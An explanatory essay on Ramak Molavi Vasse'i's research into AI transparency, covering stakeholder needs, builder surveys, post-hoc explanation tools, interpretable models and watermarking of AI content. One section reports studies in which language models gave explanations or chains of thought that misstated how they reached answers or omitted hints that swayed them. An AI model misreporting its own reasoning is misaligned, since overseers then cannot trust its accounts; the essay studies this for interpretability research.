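# Ramak Molavi Vasse'i on AI transparency, disclosure and watermarking rules

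## Ramak Molavi Vasse'i and the idea of meaningful transparency

Ramak Molavi Vasse'i is a German lawyer and researcher who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence. Her main subject is AI transparency, meaning what the people who build and run AI systems should disclose about them, and to whom. From September 2021 to April 2024 she led the Meaningful AI Transparency project at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser. The project produced two reports. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) asked how well companies explain their AI systems. Her co-author, Jesse McCrosky, worked as a data scientist at the consultancy Thoughtworks. In *In Transparency We Trust?*, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024) examined the labels and hidden marks that identify AI-made text, pictures, sound and video. Both reports appeared while the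 European Union was finishing its AI Act, and they deal with duties that the Act was about to create.

Mozilla lists her as a senior researcher in its Insights team, and called her Research Lead, AI Transparency, when it announced the second report in February 2024. That year she was also a visiting lecturer at the University of Potsdam and an adviser on AI governance. She publishes as The Law Technologist, and the list *100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics* included her in 2023. Her best-documented talk is *AI Transparency in Practice demystified! Ask us Anything!*, a 2023 session at Mozilla's festival, MozFest, in which she and McCrosky took questions on the first report on the day they launched it. There is less public information about her after April 2024, so the two reports, both co-written, remain the main evidence of her views.

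### What makes transparency meaningful

A company can meet a demand for transparency by publishing a great deal that nobody can use. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky set a stricter standard. Meaningful transparency, as they define it, provides "useful and actionable information tailored to the literacy and needs of specific stakeholders", a stakeholder being anyone with an interest in the system. They treat it as a means to an end, and the ends are practical ones. Someone should be able to object to a decision, opt out, judge whether the decision was fair, or find out who is responsible for the system. They put two questions to any piece of information:

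1. Can this person, with their own viewpoint and level of knowledge, understand it?
2. Does it serve the reason for which they need it?

Many disclosures pass one of these tests and fail the other. Anyone can understand a notice that reads "we use AI to improve our service", but it gives them no grounds to object to anything. A complete technical description of a model might include the flaw that cost someone a welfare payment, but that person would be very unlikely to find it.

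Bad transparency can also do harm. Too much information makes people tired and cynical, which Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky call transparency fatigue. They say cookie banners have already had this effect. Information in the wrong form can also create an illusion of control. This already happens under privacy law, when a website shows a long policy, the visitor clicks "accept", and responsibility for what happens to the data seems to move from the company to the visitor. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky fear that disclosure will replace accountability in AI in the same way.

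Trust is also a poor measure of success, although the authors hope that transparency will increase it. They cite research in which people trusted an AI system simply because they had received a lot of information about it, and other research in which effective transparency made users more willing to question the system's recommendations. If both findings hold, a rise in trust might mean that the disclosure worked or that the amount of information made people less critical. It is better to measure what people can do with the information.

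The standard depends entirely on what particular groups need, and the authors recommend establishing those needs with representatives of each group. Their own survey and interviews, however, covered 59 "builders" (the report's word for people who design, develop or deploy AI systems). They did not survey the patients, borrowers or benefit claimants these systems affect. This is a weakness, because their account of what those people need is informed judgement that someone would still have to check with them.

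### Why explainability is only one part

Much of the debate about AI transparency concerns explainability, the ability to say why a system gave a certain output. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky consider it one part of transparency and think other kinds of information can matter more.

One is the system's purpose, which they look for in its metric, the quantity the software tries to raise or lower. A firm might advertise a pricing tool as a way to find prices that reflect the market when the tool in fact maximises property owners' profits. A tenant could receive an accurate explanation of one rent (floor area, district, time of year) without learning about that aim. Similarly, YouTube has described its recommendation system as helping people discover videos they love, but the video a person is most likely to watch may not be one they love, and outsiders do not know what mix of metrics the company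 uses.

The origin of the data matters for similar reasons. If researchers count cases of a disease by hospital diagnosis, communities that rarely go to hospital will look healthier than they are, and a model built on those records will have the same error. One fact can also be a proxy for another. In many places a home address reveals a lot about wealth and ethnicity, so a model that uses addresses may in effect be using ethnicity, even if its designers didn't intend this.

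The authors' list also includes effects on society and the environment, including the electricity a system uses and the resulting carbon emissions. Another item is responsibility, meaning the name of a person or organisation that has to answer for a decision. A company can provide this without any science, by giving a contact address or sending a letter that confirms the decision and explains how to dispute it.

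Explanations can even obscure who is responsible. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky cite an analysis which found that people may blame the explanation and overlook the developers. They also cite its warning that patients could be blamed for a decision because an explainable system makes them seem to have controlled it.

General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT fit this scheme less well, because it is hard to know what to ask about a system with no fixed purpose. The authors suggest looking to the organisation that deploys the system, which usually has a particular use in mind. AI agents, which plan, keep a memory and operate other software, add to the difficulty. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, argues that explanation methods designed for single predictions work poorly for agents. It lists an agent's goals, plans, memory and use of tools among the things that should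 be open to inspection. Explaining a single output accounts for even less of an agent than it did of the models of 2023.

### Seven groups and what each needs

Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky distinguish seven groups of stakeholders.

| Group | Who belongs to it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Data scientists, engineers, designers and closely involved product owners | Detail on data and model behaviour, to find errors and notice when accuracy declines after release |
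| Clients and expert users | People who operate a system in their work, often as paying customers: a doctor looking for signs of cancer, a recruiter with hundreds of CVs | How the system works, what it does badly, and under what conditions they may put it to a new use |
| End users | Consumers of a product or service, such as a buyer on eBay or someone who posts on Instagram | What their own input will do, for example what happens if they give a certain answer |
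| Subjects | People and small firms on the receiving end of a decision or prediction, such as a delivery driver whose pay an algorithm sets | Enough to understand the decision and contest it |
| The public | Society at large | Risks and effects that do not show up in any individual case |
| Watchdogs | Non-governmental organisations, working with journalists and academics | Access to data and systems, so that they can investigate and explain what they find |
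| Regulators and auditors | Policymakers, enforcement and standards bodies, independent auditors | Complete information, to write rules, check compliance and see whether a law is working |

The list includes the public separately because a system can satisfy everyone who deals with it directly and still do damage. The authors' example is a health insurer that offers a better rate to people with an extremely healthy lifestyle. Customers who get the discount have no complaint, but premiums then rise for people who cannot afford to live that way, and no explanation given to the discounted customers would reveal the increase.

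Watchdogs matter largely because the other channels work badly. They uncover information that companies have not volunteered and tell the people it concerns. They also expose what the authors call transparency washing, the release of incomplete, wrong or misleading information just to satisfy a demand.

These categories are roles with loose boundaries. An advertiser who pays a platform is a client, while someone who posts there for free is an end user. The authors count those who deploy a system as builders, but they also observe that, increasingly, one organisation builds a model and another puts it into a product. By this definition, a hospital that buys and deploys a diagnostic tool is a builder, although its doctors are expert users and may know nothing about how the tool was made. Someone applying the scheme has to ask what a person is trying to do at that moment, because a job title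 doesn't determine the role.

### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to a bank for a loan. A model the bank bought from a software firm gives her a low score, and the bank turns her down.

She needs to know which facts about her lowered the score so that she can check them. The record may still show a debt she repaid last year, for example. She also needs to know what would have to change for the bank to say yes, who there can reverse the decision, and how long she has to object, but she has no use for the model's architecture.

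The bank's loan officer must also judge how much weight the score deserves. Knowing what sort of borrowers the software firm had data on helps, because a model built on customers in one region may misjudge those in another. The bank's managers should know whether the score estimates the risk of default or the profit the bank can expect, since these can point to different customers. They also need to be told about changes to the model. One builder told Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky that firms in fields such as financial services may retrain their models every hour or even more often, so a description from the day of purchase can quickly go out of date.

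A regulator cares about this applicant mainly as one of thousands. It has to compare refusals across groups of applicants, find out where the data came from, look at the test results, and decide whether the bank or the software firm is responsible for mistakes.

No single document could do all this. Even if the letter to the applicant truthfully listed her address among the factors, neither she nor a regulator could tell from it that the bank refuses people in her district twice as often as people elsewhere with the same income and debts. That pattern appears only across many cases. The regulator's file wouldn't help her either. It might run to hundreds of pages, nearly all about other people, and she wouldn't find the old debt in it. Parts of the file should also stay confidential, because it would hold other borrowers' personal data and might describe the bank's checks for fraud. A builder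 in the 2023 study warned that explaining fraud-prevention measures also shows fraudsters how the detection works.

The applicant can leave some of what she cannot judge herself to others. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky call this delegation and compare it to car safety, where buyers rely on standards bodies and regulators to assess each model. Delegation works only if the delegate's interests match those of the people it acts for, and if the delegate gets the information and looks at it.

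Disclosures could reasonably be more uniform than this example suggests. Raza and colleagues propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet", a standardised record meant to support several transparency objectives at once. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) begin much as Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky do, by asking what AI companies should publish, for whom, and which decisions it might inform. Wallace works at Partnership on AI, whose disclosure recommendations the essay discusses, and Allison-Hope has it as a client. They also want disclosures to be more consistent and easier to compare. Tailoring makes that harder, because banks that each write letters in their own way can't easily be compared. A bank could meet both aims by keeping one standard record and using it to produce different documents. The applicant would still get a letter and the regulator a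 file, but both would be based on the same facts, and an auditor could check one against the other.

### Where AI-made content fits in

The 2023 report ended with an announcement that the project would turn to the AI Act's planned rules on labelling AI-generated content, and the 2024 report followed from that. In it, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh describe their topic as "a subset of the broader topic of Meaningful AI transparency". A label or watermark indicates only whether software made or altered a piece of content. Meaningful transparency also covers the data behind the system, its social and environmental effects, its fairness and the chain of responsibility. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh deliberately leave these out.

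In one of their examples, an AI-generated 55-second video appeared to show Zambia's president, Hakainde Hichilema, announcing that he would not stand in the country's 2026 election. Voters mainly needed to know that Hichilema never made the speech, and a clear label would have been enough for that. Hichilema already knew it, but he would have wanted to find out who made the video and who could take it down. A regulator would have asked which company's tool produced it, and whether that company and the platforms that carried the video had met their obligations. The label therefore passes both of the 2023 tests for voters but fails the second for Hichilema and the regulator.

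More information is not always the remedy. Editing software can record every step a designer takes, which would help to show how artificial an image is. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh object that such a record amounts to surveillance of the people who make content, and that it could expose political activists who have to work in confidence. They also worry, again, about shifting the burden to users, who may already have too much to read and would have to notice a visible label and act on it. This is one reason they prefer marks that software can detect.

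## What AI builders said about explaining their systems

For their 2023 report, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky surveyed 52 builders who had already tried to make AI systems transparent, and interviewed another seven. The 52 included 5 developers, 9 software engineers, 9 machine-learning engineers and 9 data scientists. The other 20 had jobs such as product manager, tester or internal auditor. They found participants through LinkedIn, Twitter, GitHub and Slack, through contacts in AI ethics, and at start-ups that sell transparency services.

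Only 19 people finished all 48 questions, and the authors say the sample cannot represent builders in general. Still, these respondents had a declared interest in transparency and probably do more about it than their colleagues, so where they did little, the rest of the industry was probably doing less. The same reasoning doesn't apply to their opinions, because someone who has worked with explanation tools for years may distrust them more than a newcomer would.

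The survey is also old. Molavi Vasse'i's call for participants, *Mozilla research survey on AI Transparency Best Practices*, set a deadline of 18 February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### What builders did, and for whom

Builders mostly worked on transparency for their own purposes. The 48 respondents who ranked 12 motives put debugging and accuracy highest and cited legal compliance and audits least. One interviewee expected management to enforce transparency only if it became mandatory. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky thought the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would change this. Their own figures give some support, as they are consistent with companies doing what the law spells out, though the samples are tiny. Of 16 respondents, 14 said their organisation assessed the privacy implications of its AI models, a subject on which detailed law already existed. Only about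 7 of 15 had assessed effects on individuals and society, and 9 of 15 said their organisation did not address environmental impact.

Builders gave information about their systems mainly to paying customers. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky received 26 answers about clients and expert users, who got, for example, reports on past decisions, breakdowns of a decision by factor, and descriptions of the data. Only one respondent answered the question about people affected by decisions, saying that such a person generally cannot debug the system. None of 26 respondents described currently giving information to watchdogs, and no participant was working on information for the general public.

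Builders did not use the methods they thought best, even to inform clients. The 16 who ranked ways of informing clients ranked dashboards high, but none of the respondents' organisations offered one. They ranked model cards (short standard descriptions of a model) last, although builders often used them.

Of 24 respondents, 92% said they understood the metric their system was optimising. But only 68% of 25 respondents thought this metric matched the system's stated goal. The other 32% saw a difference or doubted that the metric was appropriate.

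Builders also had little faith in explanation tools. Of the 19 who answered the question on trust, none fully trusted the explanations, 63% distrusted them outright, and 37% were sceptical or unsure. They complained of wrong or misleading explanations, poor usability, and the information lost when an explanation simplifies the model. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky had hoped to recommend particular tools but decided it would be premature.

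### How a post-hoc explanation works

The best-known example of a post-hoc tool is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain a single output of any model. It never looks inside the model. It changes the input and watches what happens to the output:

1. Break the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of an image.
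2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts missing.
3. Run every copy through the original model and record the result.
4. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original case.
5. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, that reproduces those results as closely as possible.
6. Show the weights in that formula as the explanation.

In the fifth step the tool looks for the formula *g* with the smallest total error:

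$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here *f* is the original model, *z* is an altered copy, *z′* lists the parts still present in *z*, and *π(z)* is the weight *z* gets for closeness. A limit on the number of parts keeps the formula short enough to read.

Explanations can be very useful to a builder. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a classifier that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group. Anyone could recognise this fault from the explanations, but the accuracy score did not reveal it.

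For the woman whose bank refused her a loan, the same method is riskier. Suppose she owes €12,000 and the bank's model penalises only debts above €10,000, all by the same amount. A weighted sum cannot represent a sudden step, so it spreads the penalty out and makes it look as if each €100 she repays will help a little, when nothing changes until she has repaid €2,000. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained.

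LIME's explanations also depend on chance and on the tool's settings. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME draws its altered copies at random, which makes the explanation itself uncertain. Someone also has to decide how similar a copy must be to the original to count as close, and there is no obviously right answer.

Correlation causes a different kind of error. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Since all three are correlated in the data, a second model could imitate its predictions quite well with a rule based on race. That rule would be a false explanation of how the first model made its predictions.

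Recent tests suggest that the builders' distrust was reasonable. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) checked LIME and SHAP, a popular tool that divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. On Californian housing data, both failed a faithfulness check 6% of the time. On wine-quality data, SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%, so a good result on one problem doesn't guarantee a good result on another. However, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) cites evidence that several common measures of fidelity give wrong scores even on transparent models, where researchers know the right answer.

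Researchers don't fully agree on what makes an explanation faithful, and this affects the letters banks send to people they refuse credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines a US bank's proposal for choosing the reasons it gives in these letters, called adverse action notices. The bank would give a fixed number of reasons, picking those with the highest average contribution under one version of SHAP. Another defensible definition of faithfulness could lead to different reasons for the same refusal.

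Practitioners have nevertheless increasingly used these tools in their daily work since 2023 and adapted them to their own stakeholders, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026). In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods. About 44% said the methods had helped significantly and 32% said moderately, which seems much more positive than the 2023 survey results. But 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only three people (8.8%) gave legal compliance as a goal.

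The two surveys asked different questions, and people who like the tools may have been more willing to answer the later one. The results are also compatible. A tool that is sometimes wrong still saves builders time because builders, unlike loan applicants, can test a doubtful explanation against the data.

### Rudin's alternative

Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky therefore advise builders to consider an interpretable model wherever people must be able to trace a decision. They take the argument from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and repeat her main example. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that a program called CORELS derived from data on Broward County, Florida:

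- If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on the Broward County data. The list is also much easier to apply correctly. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error.

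Anyone can read the list and disagree with it. A defence lawyer would see at once that the first rule applies to every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. Interpretability gives the lawyer a specific rule to challenge, though it doesn't make the rule fair.

Rudin calls the usual objection that simple models are less accurate a myth, at least for data arranged in meaningful categories such as age, income or number of offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped far more, because the team could find and correct mistakes in the data. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky accept that complex models are sometimes more accurate, but think this happens less often than people assume.

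COMPAS is a weaker example than it first appears. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could interpret it if the company published it. The comparison shows that courts can do without an expensive secret formula, but not that three rules can match the best complex model. That claim depends on Rudin's other evidence. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky mention that critics have described COMPAS as racially biased. Rudin argues that the best-known analysis behind that charge, by the news organisation ProPublica, made the mistake described above, because it built a second model that used race and concluded that COMPAS used race too.

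Interpretable models also take more expertise to build, and many organisations have nobody who can do it. Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would make companies report how accurate an interpretable model would be. This seems easier to enforce, and it would test case by case the objection that interpretable models are less accurate.

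### What the advice means for language models

A large language model works on raw text and has billions of internal values, so it can't be read as a short list of rules. Moshkovitz, Rudin and their colleagues accept that nobody knows how to write most such models in an interpretable form, and that post-hoc methods are often the only ones available.

Some researchers are trying to change that. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Before it produces a word, its calculation passes through a layer that represents more than 33,000 human-readable concepts. The model scores each possible word by adding up contributions from these concepts and from a remainder they don't cover, so the breakdown of each score is exact. Its average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized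 models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

In January 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* still reported that models of this type typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks. Steerling-8B is evidence that the loss in performance can be slight, though it is a small model by current standards. It is also interpretable in a much weaker sense than Rudin's list. A loan officer can check three rules by hand, but would need a summary of a sum over thousands of concepts and would have to trust the names the researchers gave them.

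Most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer ask it, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before answering. Either explanation may differ from how the model computed the answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers looked inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

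Other experiments put a suggested answer into the question and check whether the model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, although it often changed the models' answers. Critics say such tests can exaggerate the problem, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, and newer models may do better. Many researchers who use chains of thought don't run such checks, and 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers that used them relied on them as an account of how the model worked.

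Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, got a more favourable result by testing whether explanations help people or software predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models questions on topics such as a patient's risk of heart disease. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, once with the first model's explanation and once without it. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some usable information about themselves.

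However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Rudin's objection to post-hoc tools applies here too. If one explanation in ten is wrong and you can't tell which, you can't safely rely on any of them.

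The loan applicant would be especially badly served, because she mainly needs to know what would have to change for the bank to approve her loan. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested models on this kind of explanation. Unless asked for the smallest change, the models tended to propose changes that would alter the decision but were far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they often proposed one that would not alter the decision.

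The 2023 advice is therefore still useful, but mainly for deciding where to use a language model. A bank could have one read payslips and fill in an applicant's income and debts, then apply a short scoring rule that its staff can check. If the model misread a payslip, the wrong figure would appear in the applicant's file, where she could point it out. If the model made the whole decision, she would have only its stated reasons to go on.

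### When transparency replaces accountability

Unreliable explanations make the report's other warnings more serious. Builders doubted that more information would help the people affected. One told Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky that people might cope with explanations of a few individual systems, but not once every service used AI and came with an explanation. This transparency fatigue gets worse with each additional notice, even if every notice is clear. Another builder thought that more transparency of this type could reduce trust.

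The illusion of control is harder to detect. Builders reported that doctors and other experts often don't admit when they don't understand an explanation, so the builders never find out. The public may keep quiet too, so a company can't reasonably take silence as a sign of understanding.

Responsibility can then easily shift to the wrong person. The bank sends the applicant a list of factors, and if she doesn't object by the deadline, the bank treats the matter as settled because she had the information. In effect, checking the model has become her job. Yet the list may come from a tool that most of the 19 builders who were asked would not trust. Transparency supports accountability here only if the bank has to answer for the decision whether or not she understood the list.

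One builder feared that explanations would help people write malware that evades detection, just as they could help fraudsters. Rudin answers the general worry about gaming by arguing that people can game a system mainly when it measures the wrong thing. If a credit score reflects creditworthiness, people who try to raise it will become better borrowers. Her argument works for credit but not for fraud, because a thief who learns which payments trigger an alarm will make different ones.

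Others worried about trade secrets. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky answer that transparency requires companies to describe and explain their systems, but not to publish their algorithms or data. This meets part of the concern, but publishing an interpretable model's rules gives the product away. Rudin admits this and suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that the public can then use freely. She also points out that secrecy lets a company profit from a tool while someone else serves a prison sentence caused by the tool's mistakes.

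Leaving oversight to regulators, as with car safety, deals with both objections better than publication does. An inspector can examine fraud rules or a proprietary model in confidence, and the public doesn't have to read anything. But a car changes little after its crash test, while a bank may retrain its model within an hour of an inspection. A regulator would need continuing access and staff who understand the models, and one interviewee doubted that governments had enough such staff. The applicant would also still need someone at the bank who can correct her file, since the regulator would approve the model without reviewing her case.

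## How labels and watermarks work and how well they reveal AI content

Someone who comes across a photograph online has a simpler question than the loan applicant: is it real? Often the true answer is "partly". Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh therefore place content on a scale of syntheticity, which they compare to the processing of food:

- Raw content comes straight from a person or a camera, such as a drawing or an unedited photograph.
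- Minimally edited content has small corrections. Someone may have run a text through the grammar checker Grammarly or adjusted a picture's contrast.
- Ultra-processed content began with a person, but software has changed its substance, for example by putting another face on a body or rewriting whole paragraphs.
- Fully synthetic content comes entirely from an AI system.

Their report is about the harm that the last two kinds can do, such as fraud, fake election videos and sexual deepfakes. But an "AI-generated" label is either there or not, so someone has to decide where on the scale it starts. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has met the same difficulty. Its *How can tech firms help users spot deepfakes?* (2025) recommends telling people how a creator used AI as well as whether they did.

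### Seven ways to mark content

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh divide disclosure methods into human-facing ones, which people can see or hear, and machine-readable ones, which need software to read.

| Method | What it adds | Who or what reads it | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual label | An icon or words on the content | Anyone who can see it | Easy to remove or alter; may cover part of the picture |
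| Audio label | A spoken notice or sound, such as "I am a chatbot" at the start of a call | Anyone who can hear it | Interrupts the recording; easy to miss if it comes late |
| Description | A caption, tag or screen of text | Anyone who reads it | Gets lost when someone downloads a video without its caption |
| Metadata mark | A record attached to the file, with details such as author, time and software | Software that opens the record | Many platforms drop it; easy to change |
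| Frequency mark | Slight changes to the patterns that make up a picture or sound | A matching detector | Hard to embed; careless changes are noticeable |
| Cryptographic mark | Hidden information that requires a key | A detector with the key | Someone has to store and distribute keys safely |
| Statistical mark | A slight bias in pixels, sounds or words that shows up only across many of them | A matching detector | Complex to embed and to read |

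Labels are cheap, and people understand a familiar icon at once, but the wording is harder to get right. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh cite a study in five countries in which people linked the words "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. An honest illustrator who used one of these words could lose readers' trust. Labels also don't prove whether AI was used, since a forger can leave one off and anyone can put one on work made without AI.

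To add a frequency mark, software breaks a picture down into patterns, from gradual changes in brightness across the whole frame to fine detail. It then slightly alters some of the gradual patterns, which ordinary editing disturbs least. An error-correcting code helps the detector read the mark even when part of it is lost.

### Signed records and hidden signals

SynthID and C2PA use different techniques, but Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh's report classes both as cryptographic watermarking. SynthID is Google DeepMind's marking system, and C2PA is a standard from a coalition whose supporters include Adobe, Microsoft and Google.

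According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), SynthID hides a signal in the image, video, audio or text itself, and a matching detector can still find the signal after someone has cropped or compressed the file. C2PA mainly attaches a digitally signed record, called Content Credentials, to the file. Software can check the signature, and the check fails if anyone has altered the record or the file.

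A signed record can give details such as which tool made a picture, and it is very hard to forge, but a file that has lost its record looks like any other file. A hidden signal stays with the picture but usually carries much less information. The report treats the two as one method, so it describes cryptographic watermarks both as extremely difficult to remove and as easy to lose by copying and pasting text. The second description fits a record kept in a file's metadata or formatting, but not a watermark carried by the choice of words. Ofcom avoids this confusion by treating watermarks and provenance metadata as separate measures.

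### How Aaronson's text watermark works

The report's most detailed example is a watermark for text that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson designed while on leave at OpenAI. A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then normally draws one at random. Aaronson leaves the probabilities alone and changes the draw. He explained the rule in an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety:

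1. For each candidate token, feed the token, the few tokens before it and a secret key into a pseudorandom function, a formula whose results look random to anyone without the key. The result is a number *r* between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate *r*^(1/*p*) for each candidate, where *p* is its probability.
3. Choose the candidate with the largest result.

Suppose the text so far is "The morning was", and the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.7 and "wet" 0.3. The key happens to give "cold" an *r* of 0.5 and "wet" an *r* of 0.9:

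$$0.5^{1/0.7}\approx 0.37 \qquad\qquad 0.9^{1/0.3}\approx 0.70$$

"Wet" wins, although it was the less likely word. After different words the key would give different numbers, and "cold" would win more often. In fact it wins exactly 70% of the time. The chance that the result for "wet" falls below some value *x* is *x*^0.3, and averaging this over every possible result for "cold" gives

$$\int_0^1 0.7\,x^{-0.3}\cdot x^{0.3}\,dx = 0.7$$

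So each token appears as often as it would have without the watermark, and the quality of the writing doesn't suffer. One side effect is that a fixed key makes the model give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, as Meta researchers Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TextSeal*, a paper on their own watermark. They restore variety by switching at random between two keys.

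The detector needs the text and the key, but not the prompt or the probabilities. It works out *r* again for every token and adds up a score:

$$S=\sum_t \ln\frac{1}{1-r_t}$$

"Wet", with its *r* of 0.9, adds 2.30 to the score, whereas a token with an *r* of 0.5 adds 0.69. A single high *r* doesn't show that a text is watermarked, because a tenth of the tokens in a human's text will have an *r* above 0.9 by chance. Over a whole text, unmarked tokens add an average of 1 each, and marked tokens add more because the rule tends to pick tokens with a high *r*.

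The gap is easiest to calculate for a model that always chooses between two equally likely tokens. With the watermark, it picks the one with the larger *r*, which adds 1.5 to the score on average. After 200 tokens, unmarked text scores about 200, give or take 14, and marked text scores about 300, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

Real text is more predictable. After "The ball rolls down the", the model gives "hill" a probability above 99%, so it picks "hill" almost regardless of the word's *r*, and the choice gives the detector no signal. A list of prime numbers carries hardly any signal for the same reason. Aaronson calculated that halving a text's average unpredictability quadruples the number of tokens the detector needs. OpenAI built a prototype, and Aaronson reported in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough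 for a reasonable signal.

The scores of unmarked text follow a known distribution, so whoever runs the detector can set the rate of false alarms in advance. However, watermarks can be removed, as Ofcom confirmed when it tested three open-source tools.

If a company published its watermarking key, anyone could check a text for the watermark, but anyone could also write something vile and mark it as the company's output. If the company keeps the key secret, the public depends on it to run the detector. Aaronson told AXRP that he did not know how to build a watermark that everyone could check but only the company could add.

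OpenAI never used the scheme, partly because it feared that customers would leave for a competitor without watermarks. Google DeepMind put something very similar into Gemini as part of SynthID, according to Aaronson in *Theory and AI Alignment*. At the end of 2025, people still had to apply for access to SynthID's text detector, and Google had approved few of them, so it was little help to Aaronson's colleagues who wanted to check students' essays.

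### A detector that guessed from style

OpenAI did release a different kind of detector in January 2023, and Aaronson was one of its four authors. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes a language model trained on pairs of human-written and AI-written texts on the same topic. It learned how the two tend to differ and used those differences, rather than a watermark, to estimate whether a text was written by AI.

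On a set of difficult English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through it, 100 of them AI-made:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 AI-made essays | 26 | 74 |
| 900 human essays | 81 | 819 |

Three out of four accused students would be innocent, and most of the AI-made essays would go undetected. The share of accused students who are innocent depends heavily on how common AI-made essays are. If half of the 1,000 essays were AI-made, the classifier would flag 130 AI-made essays and 45 human ones. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh give the month as June).

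A watermark detector set to a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would probably flag none of the 900 honest students' essays. But it would miss every AI-written essay that had no watermark or had one made with another company's key.

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh use the classifier's failure to argue that machine-readable marks need better detectors. They also cite evidence that detection tools flag writing by non-native English speakers more often. These are good reasons to distrust software that guesses from style, but they have almost no bearing on software that looks for a known signal. They also write that current watermarking schemes "are not designed for detection", which is wrong for Aaronson's scheme, whose whole purpose is to allow detection. Their stronger point is that the necessary detectors often don't exist.

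### The fitness check

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh assess how well human-facing and machine-readable methods would reduce the harms of undisclosed AI content. They call this a fitness check, a term from the European Commission, and judge the methods on effectiveness and, where possible, sustainability, two of the OECD's criteria for evaluating public policies. They rate human-facing methods "low" and machine-readable methods "fair".

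Molavi Vasse'i gives labels a low rating for effectiveness because they work only if people notice them, understand them and care. People who mean to deceive won't add a label, and honest creators may resist one that spoils their work. Labels may also add to transparency fatigue.

Even a perfect label would come too late to prevent some harms. A sexual deepfake humiliates its victim even if viewers know from a label that it is fake. The report mentions fake explicit images of Taylor Swift that drew 47 million views on X.

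One of their arguments is weaker. They doubt that labelling can last if the consultancy Gartner was right to predict that 60% of the data used to develop AI and analytics would soon be artificial. That forecast is about data for building software, so it doesn't show how much of what people see online will be synthetic.

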